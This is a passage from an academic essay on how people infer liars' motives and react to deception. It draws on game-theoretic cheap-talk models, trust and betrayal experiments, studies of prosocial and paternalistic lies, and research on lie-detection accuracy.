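6. If the answer still isn't precise enough, guess at the missing motive or belief and go back to the third step.

The second step can save a lot of work. If Jones and Pratt are equals, Jones may ignore Pratt once he detects an ulterior motive. If Pratt is his superior, the details of the motive matter more, because a lie might be a hint that Pratt would like some flattery himself, or that he expects Jones to keep quiet at the next staff meeting.

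The emergency-room patient who asks for Vicodin is a good example of when to stop early. In Bridewell and Isaac's 2011 version of the story, he says he has a terrible headache, and the doctor asks whether he has tried a pain reliever like Tylenol. He replies that he is allergic to Tylenol, but that Vicodin really helped last time. Both drugs contain acetaminophen, so his claims conflict.

A naive doctor believes everything the patient says and decides to give him Vicodin. She then works out that he must be allergic to that as well, notices the contradiction, and perhaps offers him ibuprofen. She avoids a mistake without thinking about his motives, but learns nothing about him. A sceptical doctor, whom a nurse has warned that the patient is an addict, treats his statements as things he wants her to believe rather than as facts about his health. She then imagines believing them and asks herself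 what she would do. She would give him Vicodin, which suggests that this is what he wants.

A doctor may not know why a patient who reports a headache wants Vicodin, but Isaac and Bridewell think she can act without finding out, by treating him if he is honest and turning him away if he is lying. This seems hasty, because a patient with an ulterior motive may really be in pain. Knowing that he has some ulterior motive gives the doctor a reason to withhold Vicodin, but she should still look for the cause of the headache.

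FIDE represents what the doctor thinks at a given moment. Isaac and Bridewell admit that their recipe for getting her from one state of mind to the next falls well short of a full procedure. FIDE also has no probabilities, so a program can use it to represent the patient as lying or honest, but not to calculate how much a nurse's warning should count against a plausible story.

### The odds on the car lot

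Probability theory provides a way to do that weighing. Suppose a buyer knows that 60% of cars like the one he is looking at have good wheels. Half of all sellers have an overriding motive, and call the wheels "great" whatever their condition. The other half are honest. An honest seller says "great" whenever the wheels are good, and also says it by mistake about 10% of bad wheels. If both kinds of seller have equally good cars, 1,000 cars divide up as follows:

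| Wheels | Sellers with the motive | Honest sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Good (600 cars) | 300 say "great" | 300 say "great" |
| Bad (400 cars) | 200 say "great" | 20 say "great", 180 say "bad" |

Sellers say "great" about 820 of the cars, and 600 of those have good wheels. So when the buyer hears "great", the probability that the wheels are good is 600/820, or about 0.73. If he knew the seller was honest, it would be 300/320, or about 0.94. If he knew the seller had the motive, it would stay at 0.6, because such a seller would say "great" whether or not the wheels were good.

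If the wheels turn out to be bad, the probability that the seller has the motive is about 0.91, because 200 of the 220 sellers who praised bad wheels had it. The buyer can infer this from one false statement, without knowing the seller's character. The inference depends heavily on how careful honest sellers are. If they wrongly praised half of their bad wheels, the probability would be only 0.67.

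If the wheels prove good, the probability of a motive is 0.5, the same as before the seller spoke, so confirming the claim does not rule out the motive. Knowing that a seller has the motive does not show that the claim is false, either. Of the 500 sellers who have the motive, 300 are praising good wheels, so a buyer who assumed that their claims were false would usually be wrong. Isaac and Bridewell would still call all 500 deceptive because of how the sellers rank their goals.

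### When the listener already knows the motive

The sellers in this example follow fixed habits. A real seller can choose his words according to how the buyer will take them, and the buyer can allow for that. Economists study such situations as games of "cheap talk", meaning messages that don't directly affect anyone's gains or losses. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Thomas Schelling noted in 1960 that cheap talk works differently when people's interests coincide than when they conflict. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) developed the best-known model, inspired by cases in between, where interests partly coincide.

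*Signaling Games* (2007) gives a typical application, spending on a public project. Suppose the right amount to spend is between $0 and $1 million, with every amount equally likely. An engineer knows the right amount, and an official who doesn't know it decides what to spend. The official's loss is the square of the difference between what she spends and the right amount. The engineer would like her to spend slightly more, the right amount plus *b*, and his loss is the square of the difference between what she spends and what he would like. Because the official knows *b*, she already knows the engineer's motive and only has to work out how much she can learn from what he says, given that motive.

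Let *b* be 0.1. The engineer can't simply report the exact figure, because if the official took him at his word, he would say 0.6 when the right amount was 0.5. If she started subtracting 0.1, he would say 0.7. A vaguer message can survive, however. Suppose he says only "small" when the right amount is below some cutoff *t*, and "large" when it is above. The official's best response is to spend the middle of the range, which is *t*/2 after "small" and (1 + *t*)/2 after "large". For this to be stable, an engineer exactly at the cutoff must find the two responses equally good, so the amount he would like, *t* + *b*, has to lie halfway between them:

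*t* + *b* = ½ × [*t*/2 + (1 + *t*)/2], and therefore *t* = ½ − 2*b*

With *b* at 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3. The official spends 0.15 after "small" and 0.65 after "large". An engineer at the cutoff would like her to spend 0.4, which is equally far from both amounts. Three messages would work only if *b* were below 1/12, so this engineer can use at most two. If *b* is 0.25 or more, no cutoff above zero is possible, and nothing he says conveys any information. Even if the two wanted exactly the same thing, communication could still fail, because an official who expects to learn nothing will ignore the engineer, who then has no reason to say anything informative.

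A known motive therefore makes a speaker less informative, but not necessarily useless. The car seller is less informative than the engineer because he wants the buyer to pay as much as possible, whatever the car is worth. If every seller wants this and can say anything without penalty, they will all say whatever brings the highest price. The buyer in the numerical example learned something from "great" only because the example assumed that half of the sellers were honest.

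Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, consider investors who don't know whether a financial analyst wants to inform them or has conflicting incentives. Any such uncertainty makes full disclosure impossible, so analysts sort stocks into categories, much as brokerages do. Under certain conditions, a well-intentioned analyst can make bad news believable, but never good news.

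On the car lot, only honest sellers say that the wheels are bad, so the buyer can fully believe a seller who says this. But when honest sellers praise good wheels, they sound the same as everyone else, so other sellers' motives make the buyer doubt them too. He gives their praise a 0.73 probability of being true when 0.94 would be warranted.

### Lies that deceive nobody

*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) uses models of this kind to distinguish lying, deception and damage. A message is a lie if its accepted meaning is incompatible with what the sender knows. It is deceptive if the sender could have sent another message that would have brought the receiver's beliefs closer to the truth. It is damaging if another message would have led the receiver to a better decision.

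These definitions don't mention what the sender wants. Sobel refers to the sender's interests only when defining a bluff, which is a deceptive act that the sender wouldn't choose if the receiver knew the facts. On this approach, someone could establish that a message was deceptive without knowing the motive, if they knew what else the sender could have said and how the receiver would have interpreted it.

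A lie that everybody expects doesn't have to deceive anyone. Sobel gives the examples of sellers who exaggerate a product's quality and recommenders who overstate a candidate's abilities. If buyers and readers discount the praise correctly, they end up with accurate beliefs. In the public project example, the engineer and the official could even swap the meanings of "small" and "large". Every message would then be a lie in Sobel's sense, but the official would learn just as much.

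The official can also end up worse off when the engineer tells the truth. Suppose the right amount is 0.35. The engineer says "large", which by their convention means anything above 0.3, and the official spends 0.65, although 0.15 would have been closer. The message is damaging, but it isn't deceptive in Sobel's sense, because "small" would have convinced her that the right amount was below 0.3. She knows this will sometimes happen, but her only protection is to ignore the engineer, which would leave her worse off on average.

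Sobel adds that the ability to lie hurts the sender too. The engineer's average loss would be 0.01 if he could commit to reporting the exact figure, compared with about 0.041 with two messages and 0.093 if the official ignores him. He can't commit to this, because the official knows what he would gain by exaggerating.

### Suspicion in the laboratory

*Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents* (Oey, Schachner and Vul, 2022) tests whether real people think this strategically. In its game, two players look at a box of red and blue marbles. The sender draws ten and reports how many are red, truthfully or not, and the receiver accepts the report or challenges it. In one version, an accepted report earns the sender a point for each red marble he claims and the receiver a point for each blue one. If the receiver catches a lie, she gains five points and the sender loses five.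 If she challenges a true report, she loses five.

The researchers' model of the game is recursive. The sender estimates how likely the receiver is to challenge each possible report, while the receiver estimates how likely a sender would be to make that report after each possible draw. Since each estimate depends on the other, the reasoning could go on forever. To prevent this, the model has each player expect a mixture of opponents, some of whom act at random, while others think one step ahead, two steps ahead, and so on. It predicts that senders will tell bigger lies when the contents of the box make those lies more plausible. Simpler models, in which senders add a little to the truth or assume that receivers guess at random, predict that the contents of the box make no difference.

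In the first experiment, 212 students played 100 rounds each, alternating between the two roles, against a computer that they believed was a person. When senders wanted to claim red marbles and had drawn five, their average false report rose with the share of red marbles in the box, from 4.8 when a fifth were red to 5.5 when half were and 6.3 when four-fifths were. The 4.8 average is below the true number, perhaps because the researchers couldn't tell which false reports were intentional and counted mistakes as lies too.

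Receivers' judgments also depended on which colour earned the sender points. When half the marbles in the box were red, receivers were most willing to accept a report of about 3.6 red marbles if red earned the sender points, and about 6.6 if blue did. Oey and colleagues take this as evidence that receivers think about what the sender wants, but the receiver's own interests had changed too. When red marbles favour the sender, catching a false report of eight turns the receiver's six-point deficit for the round into a ten-point lead, whereas catching a false report of two only extends a six-point lead to ten. Receivers therefore had more reason to challenge high reports, even if they thought high and low reports were equally likely to be false.

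In the second experiment, with 258 students, the receiver saw only part of the box through a window. The sender saw the whole box and knew what the receiver could see. Senders' lies followed the receiver's view much more closely than the real contents of the box. This is good evidence that liars think about what their listeners will believe, but weaker evidence of how listeners think about liars.

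Oey and Vul (2022), in *Inferring truth from lies*, tested how listeners adjust for a sender's known goal. The sender drew 100 marbles and could change the colours of some by clicking on them before showing them to a judge. The judge guessed how many had originally been red and lost a point for each marble she was off, in either direction, so she had no stake in a high or a low answer. She knew whether the sender wanted her to guess too high or too low. On average, the 131 participants guessed about seven marbles below the number of red marbles shown when the sender wanted a guess that was too high, and about six above it when the sender wanted one that was too low.

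Judges also considered how much effort lying took. For some senders, each change took one click. For others, each change took one click more than the last, so changing four marbles took ten clicks. Judges corrected the reports less when lying was harder. They can't have learned this from their opponent, which was a computer that lied by the same average amount in both conditions.

Participants who told bigger lies as senders made bigger corrections as judges, and this relationship accounted for about a third of the remaining variation between individuals. They seem to have used themselves as a model of their opponent, much as Jones uses his own beliefs and ways of reasoning to model Pratt. If people do this outside the laboratory, someone who rarely exaggerates may be slow to suspect someone who often does.

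The players in these games knew from the rules what their opponents stood to gain. The results show that people can use a known motive to interpret a doubtful message, which is easier than discovering a hidden one. The stakes were also low, and nobody had a reputation to protect.

*Leave a trace* describes a task in which someone has stolen a snack and detectives have to work out what the suspects did from the traces they left. Its model uses inverse planning, which means reasoning backwards from an action to the plan that would explain it, and allows for suspects who anticipate this reasoning. As the model predicted, suspects changed their behaviour when they were trying to mislead. Detectives became less certain when they judged suspects who might be deceptive. This is sensible because crumbs beside someone's desk are weaker evidence if the thief may have dropped them there on purpose.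 A detective who rightly suspects a trick may therefore be no closer to knowing who took the snack.

### Checking the facts instead

A buyer can avoid much of this reasoning by paying a mechanic to inspect the wheels. If they are worn, he can ask for a lower price or walk away without knowing why the seller praised them. The inspection won't show whether the seller lied or was mistaken, but other evidence sometimes will. If the seller wrote to a colleague last week that the wheels needed replacing, that note is strong evidence that he didn't believe his own praise, whatever his reason for giving it.

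Listeners can sometimes learn from facts that a speaker withholds. *Signaling Games* discusses situations in which senders can document their claims and can't lie, perhaps because the law forbids it, but can stay silent. Suppose every seller has an inspection report. The seller with the best wheels will show his. The seller with the next best will show his too, so that buyers don't lump him together with the rest, and so on until buyers can infer from a seller's silence that his wheels are terrible. A buyer who reasons this way assumes that all sellers want him to think well of their wheels, but he doesn't need to suspect any particular seller. The argument can break down if he isn't sure that a seller has a report, since sellers with bad reports can pass for sellers with none.

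A listener can expose a false statement, and even some lies, without inferring the speaker's motive. Thinking about motives is often more useful beforehand, for deciding what to check. If a car seller keeps returning to the subject of the wheels, and they really are good, inspecting them will only confirm what he said. A buyer who wonders why the seller is so keen to discuss them may ask a mechanic to look at the engine. The buyer could instead pay for an inspection of the whole car, but listeners can rarely check everything.

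A listener comes closest to having to infer a motive when the speaker's purpose is what she needs to know. Examining a patient's head won't show a doctor that he plans to sell the pills. The woman with the holiday could have confirmed everything her neighbour told her about himself and still not known why he was asking when she would be away.

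## Experiments on how people react to being deceived

The woman whose neighbour asked about her holiday had little to complain about except his motive, but most victims of deception have other grounds for complaint. The car buyer could be angry about the bad wheels, his false belief or the seller's motive, and we can't tell which from his anger alone.

Experimenters try to find out by changing one of these things and keeping the others fixed. They mostly use games played for small sums of money, because a game lets them control what each player gains, knows and says. The games are artificial, but it would be hard to find two real buyers who lost the same amount on the same wheels, one because of a lie and the other because of bad luck.

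### Trusting a person and trusting to luck

In *Trust, risk and betrayal*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) asked whether people treat the risk that a stranger will let them down like any other risk. Their 145 participants were all students. A first player could take a guaranteed $10, or give it up for a chance at $15 and a risk of getting only $8.

In the trust game, an anonymous second player chose whether both players got $15 or the first player got $8 and she got $22. In the "risky dictator" game, the same two outcomes were possible, but chance decided which occurred. In the plain decision problem, chance decided whether the player got $15 or $8, and there was no second player.

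Each first player named the lowest probability of getting $15 at which he would give up the guaranteed $10. Someone who cared only about his average winnings would have named 2/7, or about 0.29.

| Game | What decides the outcome | Mean probability demanded | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision problem | Chance | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Risky dictator | Chance, with a second player also paid | 0.32 | 0.29 |
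| Trust game | The second player | 0.54 | 0.50 |

Each player's payoffs were the same in the last two games, so a dislike of ending up with less than someone else can't explain the gap between 0.32 and 0.54. Bohnet and Zeckhauser attribute it to betrayal aversion, meaning that people are less willing to take a risk when the bad outcome would come from betrayal rather than chance.

A short calculation gives an idea of its size. Suppose a player values the $10 and the $15 at face value, and let *u* be what the bad outcome is worth to him. He is indifferent between the certain sum and the gamble when the probability of $15 is

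*p* = (10 − *u*) / (15 − *u*)

If *p* is 0.32, *u* is about $7.65, close to the $8 the player would actually receive, but if *p* is 0.54, *u* is only about $4.13. On these assumptions, the average player behaved as if betrayal were about $3.50 worse than the monetary loss alone.

Bohnet and Zeckhauser consider other possible explanations for the gap. Players may dislike giving up control to another person or having to judge a stranger's character, or they may not want to put the stranger in an awkward position. Bohnet and Zeckhauser argue that only betrayal aversion explains why employers in other experiments pay to punish workers who put in little effort after receiving a generous wage. This shows that people resent betrayal, but that resentment may not account for the whole gap.

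The method also relies on players understanding an unusual question, which asked for the odds they would need rather than the odds they expected. Only 9 of the 31 second players in the trust game chose to be fair, and a first player who suspected this might have named a high figure as a precaution. However, Bohnet and Zeckhauser quizzed the first players until they answered test questions correctly.

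*Betrayal aversion*, a larger study by Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, found that people in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States generally demanded better odds when the outcome depended on another person than when it depended on chance. The gap was 10 to 20 percentage points in the United States, Switzerland and Brazil, according to Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal*. *The Elasticity of Trust*, by Bohnet, Herrmann and Zeckhauser, compared Switzerland and the United States with three Gulf countries. It found that people in the two Western countries based their willingness to trust more on the likelihood and cost of betrayal.

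Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011) question whether people are warier of strangers than of lotteries. In *How to explain risky choices in trust games*, they re-examine the comparison and argue that many people trust strangers on principle, without paying much attention to the odds. Such people might accept a risk with a stranger that they would refuse in a lottery. The two findings could both be right, since stating the odds one would need is a different task from deciding whether to give a particular stranger money.

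Betrayal aversion, however large, is only indirect evidence about deception, because the second player in the trust game makes no promise and tells no lies. The game shows that people care whether somebody chose to make them worse off, but it does not test whether they would mind more if that person had also lied to them.

### Punishing a false message

In *Truth or Consequences*, Brandts and Charness added the false statement. Their 212 participants, at the University of California, Berkeley, played a game in which a sender first announced whether he would make a generous or a selfish choice, but was free to do otherwise. The receiver then made her own choice without knowing what he had done.

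If the sender was selfish and the receiver made the usual move, the sender earned 12 units and the receiver earned 3. Each unit was worth $1.50. She could then reduce his earnings to 2 units, but only by giving up one of her own. Players never met the same partner twice, so she had nothing to gain in later rounds by punishing him.

In the first set of sessions, receivers decided in advance what they would do if the sender turned out to be selfish. They chose to punish him 28% of the time (19 of 69) when he had falsely announced a generous choice, and 12% of the time (5 of 40) when he had truthfully announced a selfish one. In the second set, receivers responded after learning what the sender had done, and the rates were 56% (9 of 16) and 27% (6 of 22). The groups were small, but punishment was about twice as common after a lie in both sets, and the difference was statistically significant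 when Brandts and Charness combined the sessions.

The lie cost the receivers almost nothing. At least nine in ten of them made the same move whichever announcement they heard. A receiver who regretted her move could punish the sender, which left each of them with 2 units, the same as the other move would have given them. Brandts and Charness conclude that people object to deception as such, even when it doesn't affect their actions or their earnings.

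The experiment separates the effect of the unfair outcome from that of the deception, but not the effect of the false belief from that of the motive. A deceived receiver expected at least 7 units and got 3, while a receiver who had heard the truth expected 3. The deceived receiver may have punished the sender because she was disappointed or because the sender had tried to trick her. To tell these reasons apart, Brandts and Charness would have needed some senders whose announcements were false by accident.

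Some other senders also made false announcements, saying they would make a selfish choice and then making a generous one. A receiver could reward a generous sender by giving him 2 of her 9 units. In the first set of sessions, 23% of receivers said they would do so if the sender had announced a selfish choice, and 14% if he had announced a generous one. The difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that receivers minded a false announcement when the sender was more generous than he had said he would be.

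Every participant played both sender and receiver, so Brandts and Charness could compare whether people lied with whether they punished lies. Just 11% of those who had lied as senders punished a lie as receivers, compared with 41% of those who hadn't lied.

### Whether trust recovers

People may avoid a liar even if they don't punish him. In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) had 262 people play seven rounds of a game with what they thought was the same partner. In each round, the participant could keep $6 or pass it to the partner. If she passed it, it became $18, and the partner decided how much to return.

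The partner was really a script that returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the other five. Participants saw its decision even when they had kept their money. Half of them also received a false message before each of the first two rounds. The first read, "If you pass to me I'll return $12 to you."

Among participants who received no other messages, those he hadn't lied to went back to trusting him once he started sharing. Those he had lied to regained trust more slowly and less completely. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that the deceived participants were 36 percentage points less likely to pass the money by the sixth round, and projected a permanent gap of 37 points.

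Before the third round, some participants received a promise that he would return $9 every time from then on. By the model's estimates, the promise raised the chance of passing the money in that round by 58 percentage points among people he hadn't lied to, but by only about 7 points among people he had lied to. An apology made no detectable difference to either group, but it included no explanation or offer of compensation.

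Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust harmed by deception "never fully recovers", which is a strong claim to base on seven rounds with a stranger, five of them honest. The permanent gap in trust is an extrapolation with a wide margin of error. On the other hand, the design made recovery easier than it often is in life, where someone who stops dealing with a liar may never see him reform.

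The people who received false messages also lost more money, because the messages persuaded them to pass it more often. In the first two rounds they earned an average of $1.60 per round, compared with $3.10 for those who received no messages. Some of the lasting distrust may therefore be a reaction to bigger losses.

Participants who keep their money also don't necessarily resent their partner. A partner who has twice promised $12 and returned nothing is more likely to be planning another trick than one who said nothing, and a participant could keep their money for this reason without having any feelings about the deception. The experiment supports the idea that people mind deception because of what it suggests about how the speaker will behave in the future, but it can't show that they mind it for any other reason.

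People also differ in how they interpret a past lie. *How Implicit Beliefs Influence Trust Recovery* found that people who think moral character can change were more likely to trust a partner again after an apology and a run of good behaviour. A short message arguing that character can or cannot change shifted people's beliefs.

### Lies that help the listener

The deceivers in these experiments all acted selfishly, so people may have been reacting to the selfishness rather than the deception. In *Are liars ethical?*, Levine and Schweitzer (2014) make this criticism of most earlier research, including Schweitzer's own. They designed a game in which a lie could help the person who heard it.

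A sender sees a number and reports it to a receiver, who must then pick the number. She knows nothing else and usually believes him. In one version, if she picks the true number, the sender gets $2 and she gets nothing. If she picks a wrong one, he gets $1.75 and she gets $1. The sender can therefore give up 25 cents to get her a dollar, but only by lying. In another version the payoffs are reversed, so the generous choice is to tell the truth.

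Levine and Schweitzer asked 211 observers to rate a sender's moral character from 1 to 7. They varied whether the sender lied and whether he meant to help the receiver. They also varied the result by having a computer sometimes replace his message with the opposite one, so a sender who tried to help could leave the receiver with nothing. Senders who meant to help scored 5.21 on average, and selfish ones scored 3.71. Honest senders averaged 4.98, and liars averaged 3.97. Whether the receiver got her dollar made no detectable difference to the ratings.

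The observers therefore cared most about the motive, but they also cared whether the sender lied. A sender who lied to help scored 4.80, higher than one who told a selfish truth, at 4.31. The motive also affected how dishonest a lie seemed. On a separate honesty scale, liars who meant to help scored 3.91 and selfish liars scored 2.42.

In another experiment, with 269 observers, some of the lies had no effect on what the receiver got. Observers rated the moral character of senders who told these pointless lies at 3.62, and that of senders who told the truth in the same situation at 4.64. This is the best evidence in these studies that people object to a lie apart from any harm or selfish aim. It isn't conclusive, because an observer who can't see why someone lied may suspect a bad reason. The observers also hadn't been lied to themselves, and might have cared more about the result if they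 had lost the dollar.

In the first experiment of *Prosocial lies* (Levine and Schweitzer, 2015), 121 participants received a message from a sender, then learned whether it was true and what the sender had stood to gain. They could then pass him a dollar, which would triple in value, in the hope that he would return half. Among participants whose sender had lied to help them, 56% passed the dollar, compared with 32% of those whose sender had told a selfish truth.

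These participants might have been returning a favour. But the pattern was the same when 257 others only learned how a sender had treated somebody else, with 39% trusting the helpful liar and 21% the selfish truth-teller. In a further experiment with 312 people, Levine and Schweitzer varied the lie and the motive independently. Participants trusted 48% of helpful liars and 47% of helpful truth-tellers, but only 24% of selfish liars and 26% of selfish truth-tellers. The lie made almost no difference to what people did with their money, though they said they trusted liars slightly less.

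Passing someone money means trusting his goodwill. Levine and Schweitzer designed a second game to test whether people would also trust a helpful liar's word. A partner states whether the amount of money in a jar is odd or even, and he earns the most if the participant relies on a false answer. The participant earns $1.50 by relying on a true answer, nothing by relying on a false one, and $1 by paying to check.

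Before playing, participants saw that their partner had either told four other people a lie that helped them or told them the truth at their expense. Among participants who could pass him money, 57% trusted him with it if he had lied and 40% if he had told the truth. Among those who had to decide whether to take his word, 37% did so if he had lied and 57% if he had told the truth.

This result bears on Bridewell and Isaac's thesis because a helpful liar and a selfish liar both rank some goal above truthfulness. If people minded the ranking itself, they should have distrusted both with their money, but their trust depended on which goal the liar put first. The ranking did matter when they needed to know whether to believe what the partner told them, which is the question Isaac and Bridewell designed their framework to answer.

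However, people may judge helpful liars too generously. Levine and Schweitzer's participants also placed more trust in senders whose lies benefited both sides than in senders who told the truth. Yet *Does telling white lies signal prosocial preferences* found that people who were reluctant to tell such lies tended to be more generous and cooperative in other games. Telling a lie that helps everyone requires little sacrifice, so it is weak evidence of kindness.

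These games also make a lie unusually easy to forgive. The receiver is wrong about a number or a coin for a few minutes, with only a small payment at stake, and then learns exactly what the sender knew and stood to gain. A patient who discovers that her doctor hid a diagnosis for six months has lost much more by being wrong, and she has to guess why he hid it.

### When the listener disagrees about the benefit

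*Paternalistic Lies*, a 2018 article by Matthew Lupoli, Emma Levine and Adam Eric Greenberg, examines lies whose benefit is open to question. According to Chicago Booth's summary, *When lying helps, and when it hurts*, they found that well-intentioned lies can cause strong resentment, and that the reaction depends on whether the lie brings the listener an unequivocal benefit. People may welcome a lie if they agree that it leaves them better off, as when it wins them money.

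A paternalistic liar has to guess what is good for the listener. Someone who praises a friend's weak manuscript assumes she would prefer encouragement now to better reviews later, but she may not. According to Lupoli and his coauthors, people resented such lies because they doubted the liar's good intentions, felt he had violated their autonomy, and thought he had misjudged what they wanted.

This complicates the finding that people forgive lies told from good motives. The paternalistic liar may mean as well as the sender who gives up 25 cents, but people can't tell that from the payoffs. Many apparently suspect that he lied to spare himself an awkward conversation, which must sometimes be true.

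It is also hard to tell how much of the resentment is about autonomy. A listener who thinks the liar chose wrongly for her believes she got a worse outcome, and she may mention her right to decide only because she dislikes the decision. A better test would use a lie that gave each listener what she would have chosen anyway, told by someone who could not have known what that was. If she still resented the liar, she would be objecting to his having chosen for her.

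### True statements and the feeling of being duped

A palterer misleads people by telling the truth, so reactions to paltering show how much of people's anger at being deceived is about the false statement itself. Rogers and colleagues studied this in negotiations. Negotiators who paltered thought it was more ethical than lying, because what they said was true. People who discovered that a negotiator had misled them this way judged him about as harshly as if he had lied. They were especially critical when he had paltered in answer to a direct question.

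Negotiators who paltered, or misled with true statements, tended to get better deals than honest ones, but they also ran a greater risk of ending with no deal and a damaged reputation. These results count against the idea that victims care much about whether the statements that misled them were true. A buyer who has paid too much for a bad car is helped little by the accuracy of what the seller said. Comparing palters with lies doesn't show whether he minds his false belief or the seller's purpose, since both kinds of deception involve both.

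Direct questions may matter because they remove the seller's excuses. A seller who volunteers that the car runs smoothly might just be proud of it, but if he says so when a buyer asks about past problems, he is obviously avoiding the question.

Brandts and Charness suggest that their receivers were unwilling to be "played the fool", and that self-respect may have been involved. Kathleen Vohs, Roy Baumeister and Jason Chin describe this emotion in *Feeling Duped* (2007). On their account, a person feels duped when she thinks that somebody took advantage of her and that her own willing choice helped him do it. She is angry with him and blames herself. They coined "sugrophobia" for the fear of being a sucker, and they think this fear can make people wary of good offers.

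They draw on theory and earlier research to argue that feeling duped is a distinct emotion, but they don't report new experiments that measure it. The trust games and the punishment game didn't measure it directly either, though it would explain some of their results. A player who loses money to a stranger can blame herself for trusting him, but she has no such reason to blame herself when she loses to a random draw. The emotion would also explain why Mahon's church-roof donor might find his loss more humiliating than the bank teller finds hers.

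If self-blame is a large part of the emotion, careful victims should feel less of the emotion than careless ones, even when the deceiver had the same motive and took the same amount. Experimenters could easily test this by having some players check a partner's claim as well as they could before he cheated them. If those players felt much less of the emotion, it would mean that people mind being deceived partly because of what they learn about themselves.

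### What people resent and what is wrong

The experiments support Korsgaard's claim that people resent paternalistic lies fairly well. The results for helpful lies are harder to reconcile with the Kantian argument she builds on that claim. Receivers who got a dollar because of a lie had no chance to agree to the sender's plan, but they were more likely to trust him than to trust a partner who had told them the truth. Korsgaard could say that the sender wronged them and that the dollar made them overlook it.

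The lasting distrust of the partner who broke his word about the $12 fits accounts based on trust. Betrayal aversion fits them less well than its name suggests. O'Neil holds that a person betrays trust only by breaking an obligation to the truster, but the second player in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's game had made no offer or promise. Either she had an obligation of fairness that didn't depend on a promise, or players were avoiding something broader than betrayal in O'Neil's sense.

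False belief seems to matter least to the participants. They didn't hold a false announcement against a sender who then surprised them with generosity, and they readily trusted people who had misled them for their benefit. Fehige and Wessels can still hold their view, since it is about harm rather than resentment. A consequentialist can also accept that observers ignored whether a lie helped, because judging someone's character is different from judging how his action turned out.

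People's reactions are an unreliable guide to whether someone has wronged them. Between 12% and 27% of Brandts and Charness's receivers paid to punish a sender who acted selfishly after truthfully telling them what he would do. The sender may have been greedy, but he hadn't deceived them. Receivers who had lied themselves were also much less likely to punish a lie, but their milder reaction seems a poor reason to think that deceiving them is less wrong.

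Experimenters also have to reveal a deception before they can measure how people feel about it. Kagan's businessman died without finding out that his wife and business partner were deceiving him, so he never resented them. Anyone who thinks they wronged him needs a reason that doesn't depend on his reaction.

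## Experiments on detecting lies by their motives

Most people in the place of Kagan's businessman would probably have missed the lies too, if they had judged his wife and his partner by how they looked and sounded. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 research reports in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. The judges had no special training or equipment, and they saw or heard each speaker only briefly. They were right 54% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

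### What demeanour gives away

The judges in these experiments tended to believe statements. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. Most experiments use equal numbers of each, but people mostly tell the truth in ordinary conversation, so accusations there are more likely to be wrong. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 statements are lies. Judges with the same accuracy would catch 47 of the lies and wrongly reject 351 of the 900 truths, so only about 12% of their accusations would be correct. People may become more trusting when lies are rare, but then they would miss more of them.

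The results may be poor because people look for the wrong signs, or because there are few reliable signs to find. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) tested both explanations. Judges noticed roughly the right signs, but those signs had very little to do with lying.

Bond and DePaulo also found that people look more deceptive when they are motivated to be believed. They suggest that observers expect liars to be tormented, fidget and avoid eye contact. An innocent defendant terrified of prison may behave this way too.

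Timothy Levine, a communication researcher who has studied deception for more than thirty years, writes in *Deception and Deception Detection* that people discover most everyday lies afterwards, through a confession or other evidence, and rarely by watching the liar. The car buyer, for example, learned about the wheels after he had driven home.

### Lying for a reason

If a speaker's behaviour reveals little about whether they are lying, their circumstances might reveal more. In 2010, Levine, Kim and Hamel tested the idea that people lie only when the truth won't get them what they want. In one experiment, 66 people chose between honest and deceptive messages in imagined situations. In another, 66 people wrote their own replies. In the third, 126 people had a chance to cheat for money and then answered questions about whether they had cheated.

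Between 98.5% and 100% of people were honest when the truth served their purposes, while between 60% and 64.3% were deceptive when the truth was a problem. This fits Bridewell and Isaac's picture of speakers who try to be truthful while pursuing their other goals, and who give up truthfulness only when it conflicts with them. Someone like Larry, who invents answers for pleasure, seems unusual.

The absence of a motive was much better evidence of honesty than the presence of one was of lying. People with no reason to lie almost never lied, but more than a third of those who had a reason told the truth anyway.

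The cheating experiment shows a problem with detecting lies by their motives. Only the cheaters had anything to hide, so an interviewer who knew which participants had a motive to lie would already have known who cheated. Wanting to be believed did not set the cheaters apart, because the honest participants wanted that too.

Levine, Kim and Blair, also in 2010, asked whether listeners reason about motives in this way. On their "projected motive model", listeners believe a speaker by default and become doubtful when they can imagine what the speaker would gain by lying. Few people can imagine why anyone would falsely admit to cheating, so the model predicts that they will believe confessions, true or false, more readily than denials. The judges in the experiments tended to do so. Someone who reasons like this will usually be right about true confessions and wrong about false ones.

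That may be a reasonable trade-off where false confessions are rare. A later re-examination of cheating experiments with 485 participants found many honest confessions but few false ones, even though some interviewers had made accusations or pretended to have evidence. But a suspect in a police station might confess falsely to end an interrogation or to protect someone else, and a juror who doesn't think of these motives will take the confession at face value.

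### Judges who know the incentive

Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013), in *Overlooking the Obvious*, showed judges the speaker's motive directly. To make the videos for the judges, they first had 32 students watch a clock for 15 minutes, which students find boring. Another student then told each speaker to describe either a favourite or a least favourite high school course and say whether they had liked it. Speakers who gave the answer that would be better for the experiment could leave at once with full credit, while those who gave the other answer would have to watch the clock for 15 more minutes.

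All 32 speakers gave the convenient answer, which was true for half of them and a lie for the other half.

Bond and colleagues then showed different parts of the videos to different groups of students, around 60 in most cases, who decided whether each speaker had lied.

| What the judges saw | Correct judgments |
|---|---|
| The instructions, then the speaker with sound | 99% |
| The speaker with sound | 58% |
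| The instructions | 97% |
| The speaker without sound | 51% |
| The instructions, then the speaker without sound | 76% |

Judges who saw only the instructions were nearly always right. Judges who also saw a silent video of the speaker did worse, calling 29% of the honest speakers liars and believing 18% of the liars. Bond and colleagues conclude that people trust body language so much that they will let it override much better evidence. The effect disappeared when the videos had sound, perhaps because the judges then had the speaker's words to think about and paid less attention to gestures.

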